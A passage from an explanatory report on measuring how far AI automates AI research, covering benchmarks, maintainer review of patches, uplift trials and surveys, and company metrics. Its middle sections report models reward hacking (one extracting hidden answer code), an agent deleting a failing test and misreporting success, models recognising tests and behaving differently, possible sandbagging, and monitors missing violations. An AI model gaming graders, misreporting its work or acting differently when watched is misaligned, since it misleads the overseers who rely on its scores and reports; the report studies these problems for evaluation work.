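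For safety decisions, the most useful part of a curve is where it flattens, because a low score on a curve that is still rising can't show that a model lacks an ability. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. These budgets may be large, since on MirrorCode, where agents rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. Even a flat curve supports conclusions only about the setup tested, because better tools or prompts might raise the score.

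## Whether a passing score means usable research work

Most of the scores described so far come from automatic graders, such as hidden tests or a timer. These scores can misstate an agent's ability because work that people would reject may still pass, and because test conditions may change how the agent behaves.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

For each bug report in SWE-bench Verified, an agent must write a patch, a change to an open-source project's code that fixes the bug. The grader then runs tests that human developers wrote for their own fix. In a real project, maintainers also read each patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

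METR (2026) measured how much this second step matters. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being ready to merge. Their decisions evidently depend partly on personal standards.

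METR corrects for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. Across the five models, 265 of 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests, but maintainers would merge only about 21% of all attempts, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The correction raises the merge rate to about 31%, and METR puts the average remaining gap at 24 points. It concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches.

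The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. A 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A gap of roughly 17 to 30 points would remain with any baseline in that range.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a functional error. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't do what they were supposed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

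It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore gives a reason to discount a benchmark score, but only weak evidence for discounting how fast scores improve.

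METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used larger tasks, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of changed code, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large open-source projects. Each problem had taken the project's maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches in full and judged none ready to merge, though four had passed every test.

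| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so the automatic score was little help in judging the rest of the work. But the sample is tiny. None of 15 attempts produced a mergeable patch, yet the true rate could be as high as 18%. The reviewers were also METR staff who knew that an AI had written the code, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

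METR doesn't claim that either study found a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents submitted one patch and got no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR did little to adapt the prompts and tools to the projects, and a reminder to write documentation might have fixed some of the failures. The models are also more than a year old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones.

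A patch that a maintainer rejects can still be useful. METR estimated that the patches that passed the tests in the 2025 study needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, while the original developers took 1.3 hours per problem. If those patches solved problems of average length, they saved an average of up to 52 minutes each, minus the time needed to read them. A rejected patch that passes the tests is a failure under the merge rate and a complete success under the test score, so neither measures how much work the agent saved. METR ran the comparison partly to explain why experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI tools in its productivity trial.

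Neither study tested research code, and how far their results apply to AI research depends on the kind of code. A script that a researcher runs once and throws away needs little documentation, so part of the gap would disappear. But functional errors are more serious in research, because a training script with a subtle bug can produce a plausible but false result, and perhaps nobody will ever review the script.

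Such a gap may persist as models improve because of how they are trained. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply when a program can check success. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Training could therefore raise scores on automatically graded tasks faster than it raises the quality of the work people need.

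### When a model exploits the scoring

A model that earns a score without doing the task is reward hacking. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases in its own tests, where models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models understood that people didn't want this, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

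Cheating raises a score if nobody notices it. Once evaluators do notice, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 30 honest successes, 30 successes by cheating and 40 failures. Its success rate is

$$\frac{30}{100}=30\%,\qquad \frac{30+30}{100}=60\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{30}{100-30}\approx43\%$$

depending on whether the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out.

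METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
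|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

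None of the three rules measures the model's real ability. Counting cheating as failure is right if the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but too strict if it could have and took a shortcut. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful because a model may cheat most when a task is hard. Counting them as successes measures skill at finding flaws in tests, which is a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure.

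METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for one model, but evaluators run these tests partly to check whether progress has departed from it. If they use the trend to interpret unclear results, they are more likely to miss a sudden jump in capabilities.

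Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models on 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If evaluators miss some of the cheating, a benchmark can rank a model above a more capable one that cheats less.

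Agents also misreport success outside evaluations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. A researcher who relies on an agent's summary could think such work is finished when it isn't.

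### When a model recognises the test

The newest models may have low cheating rates partly because they can tell when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had a flawed grader. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the drop in Fable 5.2's rate is large enough to take seriously.

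Models may also be able to tell what kind of test they are in. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note that METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because they noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a deliberate temptation to misbehave. If a model behaves honestly in alignment tests because it recognises them, its behaviour there is weak evidence that it doesn't cheat or hold back in capability tests, and so gives less reason to trust its capability scores. The finding doesn't by itself establish that models act on this ability.

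In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable situations from real use. The test checked whether agents heed warnings they come across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84% of test attempts, compared with 5 to 24% of real cases.

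The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. Other differences between the attempts could have produced those figures, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

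The same mechanism could raise or lower a capability score. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards may focus on that and neglect the rest of the job, raising its score without doing more useful work, while one that guesses wrongly may spend its effort on something that earns no credit. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect on tests of AI research.

Test results can still be useful when models know they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them even though its scores didn't match their level in real use. But a setting that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which can spot inconsistent tool responses or invented data.

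Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in both a model's words and its internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews transcripts, and a judge scores whether the awareness influenced a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no information about how the behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, readers can't correct the test results for it.

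### When a score is too low

A low score can come from inability, deliberate underperformance or a poor test setup. The last two are dangerous when a company treats the low score as reassurance.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers that a model might sandbag on human instructions or by its own choice. For example, it might hold back to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. So far, sandbagging is more a possibility for evaluators to rule out than an established cause of low scores on AI research tasks. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely and also found many cases of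 cheating.

Under-elicitation is much more ordinary. An agent may lack a suitable tool, receive unclear instructions or run out of budget. A better setup more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on Anthropic's kernel test. Since March 2024, METR has published guidelines for getting closer to a model's full ability, along with research meant to inform a safety margin for later improvements in tools and training. If evaluators expected such improvements to double a model's time horizon, for example, they would treat a measured horizon of five hours as ten. The right margin is hard to know because it depends on tools that nobody has built yet.

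### Checks and what they leave uncertain

The most direct check is to read transcripts of the attempts. Models now produce too much text for people to read everything, so evaluators use other models as detectors to flag suspicious passages. To help develop these detectors, METR released MALT in October 2025, a dataset of agent transcripts that people have reviewed and labelled. It contains examples of reward hacking, sandbagging and other behaviour that threatens the integrity of a test. Some examples arose naturally, and researchers prompted models to produce the others. Evaluators can run a detector on the labelled transcripts and count the examples it misses. A detector that catches prompted examples may still do worse on natural ones, particularly those from newer models.

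A model's account of its work can also mislead reviewers. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 attempts that an automatic grader had flagged, the model's account was so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. More text doesn't always help an AI reviewer. In a UK AI Security Institute simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

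Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have noticed it was being tested less often, or it may have noticed just as often without writing it down.

Only the developer can see some of the most important facts, such as whether training penalised a model for revealing its intentions in its reasoning. If it did, clean transcripts would be less reassuring. METR therefore gave OpenAI an assurance checklist before the release of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a later questionnaire, gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and told METR about internal incidents.

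METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the incidents, because this suggested it would also catch more serious misbehaviour. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders can't determine whether a model has learned this by testing the finished version, and they have few ways to verify a company's answers. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

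Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because models recognise tests. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other assessors that give them some internal access, including to training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

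## Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers

Agents working alone account for only part of AI's effect on research. In autumn 2026, people at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up the company's research mainly by assisting staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Evaluators measure this speedup as uplift.

Uplift compares what someone does with AI to what the same person would have done without it. If a task takes five hours with AI and would have taken ten without, the uplift is 2. Nobody can directly measure how long the same person takes both ways, because a person who has done a task once will be faster the second time. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, since enthusiastic users may differ in skill or work on different projects. Comparing this year's work with last year's is also unreliable, because people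 gain experience and their projects change.

A randomised trial avoids these problems by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks have about the same average difficulty, so a difference in working time should come from the AI. If AI changes the average time by a fraction $c$, the uplift is $1/(1+c)$.

### METR's trials with software developers

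METR's first trial, published in July 2025, tested AI tools from early 2025 that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them faster, misjudging its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

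METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. In February, METR released the raw results and announced that it was changing the design (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
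| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speedup. METR's bigger concern was that the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

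Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four. The whole list takes $6\times9+4\times2=62$ hours with AI instead of 100, a reduction of 38%. If the developer withholds the four tasks from the trial because they would be the most painful to do without AI, the measured reduction is only 10%. Randomisation still gives an unbiased estimate, but only for the six tasks that AI helps least.

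Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the slowest tasks, the ones they finish make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who used agents often did something else while the agent ran, which made it hard to report how long the task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

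METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. An evaluator could assign people instead of tasks, so each participant uses AI for every task or for none. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Higher pay for a shorter, more intensive experiment might persuade more people to follow the rules. Evaluators could also give everyone the same task.

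In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

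Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. Participants also can't choose tasks that suit AI. However, the 1.8 is Fable 5's advantage over another model, not its full uplift over working without AI. If people without AI had needed 12 hours to get the same result, the full uplift would be $12/4.4\approx2.7$, but the pilot had no such group. The task also has a clear numerical target, and agents already do that kind of work well.

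### When people change what they work on

Even a perfect measurement of time can give the wrong idea of uplift, because people choose different work once AI has made some of it cheap. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures:

- *Uplift on old tasks*: how many times faster people could do the tasks they would have chosen before AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks*: how many times longer the tasks they choose now would have taken without AI.
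- *Uplift in value*: how many times more valuable their output is when they can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write these as formulas. Let $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ be the time that task $j$ takes without and with AI, let $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ be how often the person does it in each case, and let $u$ be the value of all the work. Then

$$U_{\text{old}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_jx^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_jx^0_j},\qquad U_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_jx^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_jx^1_j},\qquad U_{\text{value}}=\frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

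In an example adapted from METR, an engineer spends 40 hours a week writing documents and making changes to code. AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, but a document takes an hour with or without it. The value of the week's work is $\sqrt{\text{documents}\times\text{code changes}}$, so the engineer needs some of each. Spending 20 hours on each maximizes this value, both with and without AI.

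| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per week | 20 | 20 |
| Code changes per week | 4 | 20 |
| Value of the week's work | 8.9 | 20 |

The old tasks took 40 hours without AI and would take $20+4=24$ hours with it, so the uplift on old tasks is $40/24\approx1.7$. The new tasks take 40 hours with AI and would have taken $20+20\times5=120$ hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 3. The uplift in value is $20/8.9\approx2.2$.

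Measuring uplift on old tasks gives too low an estimate because it leaves out the benefit of shifting to work that AI has made faster. Measuring it on new tasks gives too high an estimate because an engineer without AI wouldn't try to make 20 code changes a week. That engineer could produce the same value in 89 hours instead of 120 by writing about 45 documents and making 9 code changes.

Uplift in value always lies between the other two measures if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, know how much AI helps with each, and get twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. In practice, people may misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did. They may also use AI on a task just to learn how to use it. Such choices can even reverse the order of the three measures.

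The gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four building a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is $(36+120)/40=3.9$. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 1. Cunningham and Whitfill show that new-task uplift can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps weren't worth much relative to the effort they used to take.

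The tasks in METR's trials probably fell between old and new, because the developers chose them without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI.

### Asking technical workers

Timing work doesn't measure its value, so METR (2026) asked people to estimate it. The survey ran from February to April 2026 and covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. One question was about speed, and three were about different ways of measuring value. For example, respondents estimated how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI a team would need to replace them.

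The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×, while the median for speed was 3×. The theory of task substitution predicts a higher figure for speed than for value, although METR had expected a larger gap. When respondents were asked about uplift in value with the same wording for three dates, their median estimates were 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5×.

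Respondents were fairly consistent. Their answers to the different value questions correlated moderately, and METR removed only ten people for giving too many implausible or contradictory answers. But respondents could all have made the same error. Their estimate of 1.3× for March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. This makes the respondents' estimate for 2026 harder to trust, although it doesn't prove that they were wrong too, because the survey covered different people and different work.

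The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views on AI or have thought about it more than most. METR's own staff responded at a much higher rate and reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps less.

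METR looked closely at the seven people who answered at least 10× to two or more value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts didn't match its sense of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as greater value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

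METR also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. That seems roughly consistent with a large uplift, but the question was hypothetical, and employers get most of the benefit. METR suggests giving the question real consequences by taking away some respondents' access for a month. It also recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce with AI, since their answers may be less biased than the employees'.

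### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Coding agents leave records that evaluators can analyse without asking anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the study calculated

$$\text{time savings factor}=\frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

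To estimate the time with AI, the study counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person was running three agents in it. To estimate the time without AI, one language model shortened each transcript and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results. The study told the second model to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

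The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This suggests that METR's trials may have understated what AI can do, since the developers in those trials completed tasks one at a time. But people who run many agents in parallel may be adding less valuable tasks.

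The study treats these factors as soft upper bounds on real uplift. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by staff, but most were higher than the staff's. Staff also specialise, so they might have finished the work faster than a typical experienced engineer. The factors also include Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI. These tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI for one person whose work the study checked in detail. Epoch AI also uses language models as judges to estimate engineers' effort, and it similarly warns that engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

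Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose a researcher codes with AI for four hours at a time savings factor of 4 and spends the other four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken $4\times4+4=20$ hours, so the uplift over the whole day, still measured on new tasks, is $20/8=2.5$. If the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI, the uplift on old tasks is only $8/(1+4)=1.6$. A fourfold speedup in coding can therefore mean a much smaller change in what the researcher achieves.

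### Polls of Anthropic staff

The largest estimates come from AI company employees. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae describes the 12-fold figure as a maximum rather than an average. Both articles draw on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR reviewed informal polls on Anthropic's Slack.

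METR considered the polls very weak evidence. As Infobae reports, staff had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains aren't the same as faster progress by the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

It is also unclear which kind of uplift the staff had in mind. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys often think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. That is uplift on new tasks, which can rise quickly as models let people finish large but less important projects in little time. A researcher might truthfully say that this month's output would have taken a year without AI, but that wouldn't mean it was worth a year of their earlier work.

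The polls may still help show a trend. If staff answer the same question with the same biases each time, a doubling in a few months suggests that newer models help them more, though the error could grow as people take on more tasks they wouldn't have attempted before. METR found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress but called them hard to interpret, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

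### From faster people to a faster laboratory

Researchers can work much faster without their laboratory making progress much faster, because experiments still take time to run and colleagues still have to review the results. Extra output may also add little if researchers had already chosen their best ideas. An eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic staff merge each day therefore doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) infers an uplift above 2× from that rise, but others at METR disagree with his inference.

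*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a best guess that making Anthropic's staff work four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. It also argues that the real speedup of staff at the time was probably closer to 1.55× than to the 4× they had reported.

If people's work takes up a share $s$ of the time needed for progress, and AI makes only that work $u$ times faster, progress speeds up by

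$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/u}$$

If $s$ is about 0.57, making people 4 times faster ($u=4$) speeds up progress by a factor of 1.75. Making them 12 times faster raises that factor to only 2.1, and making them infinitely fast raises it to 2.3. Real research is more flexible than this, since faster researchers could, for example, design experiments that need less computing power.

In this model, a threefold difference in how fast people work only changes the laboratory's overall speedup from 1.75 to 2.1. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Both speedups fall within that range, so the laboratory's overall progress can't confirm that staff were 12 times faster.

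Measures of individual uplift can also understate AI's effect. A company might reorganise its research around agents, or let them run projects that no employee would otherwise have started. Neither change necessarily makes individual researchers faster, so a trial or survey of them could miss much of the benefit.

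## Measuring automation from company records

When a company reorganises its research around AI agents, its budget, payroll, computer logs and code change too. These records cover the whole company and don't depend on staff guessing how much AI helps them. But most of these records also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people oversee the research. Companies could take some of the metrics from existing records, but others need new tests or surveys.

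| Metric | Automation | Progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of compute between activities | ✓ | | |
| Capital share of research spending | ✓ | | |
| AI scores on research tasks | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | ✓ | ✓ | |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number and performance of researchers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
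| Researchers' use of time | ✓ | | ✓ |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Lists of actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | | | ✓ |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | | | ✓ |
| Defects in AI-generated work | | | ✓ |
| Real incidents of AI subverting research | | | ✓ |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, a rise in recorded defects may only mean that reviewers are checking more carefully. The rise is more worrying if the level of review hasn't changed and the company is also relying on AI for bigger decisions, such as whether to launch a training run.

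### Money, computers, staff and time

The capital share of research spending is

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}}\times 100$$

The capital share should rise as agents take over work from people, because the company then spends relatively more on compute and less on salaries. But larger training runs, wasted compute and higher chip prices also raise it. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on compute, a capital share of 75%. If a shortage makes the same compute a third more expensive, the share rises to 80%, although people and AI are doing the same work as before.

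Public figures allow only a crude version of this calculation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. That is 58%, but these amounts include the cost of serving customers and the salaries of staff who do no research.

How a company divides its compute is a more direct sign of automation. If agents do more of the research, the company should use more compute for internal inference (running models for its own work). Comparing this with the compute used to serve customers helps separate automation from company growth. However, a more efficient model can do the same work with less compute, and strong customer demand can leave less for internal use.

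Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. A year earlier they took at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion, so their share rose from about half to two thirds. This estimate doesn't separate agents' work from ordinary training runs, so the rise may have little to do with automation. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding rose 100-fold. That measure does isolate AI's work, but the share must have started at 1% or less for such a rise to be possible.

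The number of researchers could fall because a few people with AI can do the work of many, or because of a funding squeeze or a change of strategy. During partial automation it may even rise, because AI can make each researcher more valuable as long as some of the work, such as setting research directions, still depends on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, even as coding agents arrived.

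Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much performance varies between researchers, since AI may widen the gap between people who use it well and people who don't. Salaries, compute budgets or the number of code changes could serve as proxies for performance, but they can miss the value of a long, apparently unproductive period that leads to a breakthrough.

A company could measure how researchers use their time by installing software that classifies their on-screen activity. If people spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI and reviewing its output, that would be strong evidence of automation. But a change in company priorities could also shift people's time, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from the computer. Hours also don't measure the value of the work, because people shift towards lower-value tasks where AI helps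 most, as *My picture of the present in AI* notes.

Most of these metrics detect automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the most important step, because automating the last slow part of research could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

### Transcripts of research sessions

Companies can also use transcripts of staff working with agents to help judge the quality of the AI's work. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions had clearly succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Changes in the mix of tasks that staff hand over can explain part of such a rise, and a Claude judge may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the Claude agent it is grading.

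Anthropic also tested models' research judgment, which most benchmarks leave out. It found 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, all from sessions between January and March 2026. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had turned out then chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

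The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration but don't mention how Anthropic selected the moments. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

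### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa nevertheless argues that it implies an individual uplift above 2. His basic argument assumes that:

- a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025
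- researchers used to spend half their time coding
- AI speeds up coding but nothing else
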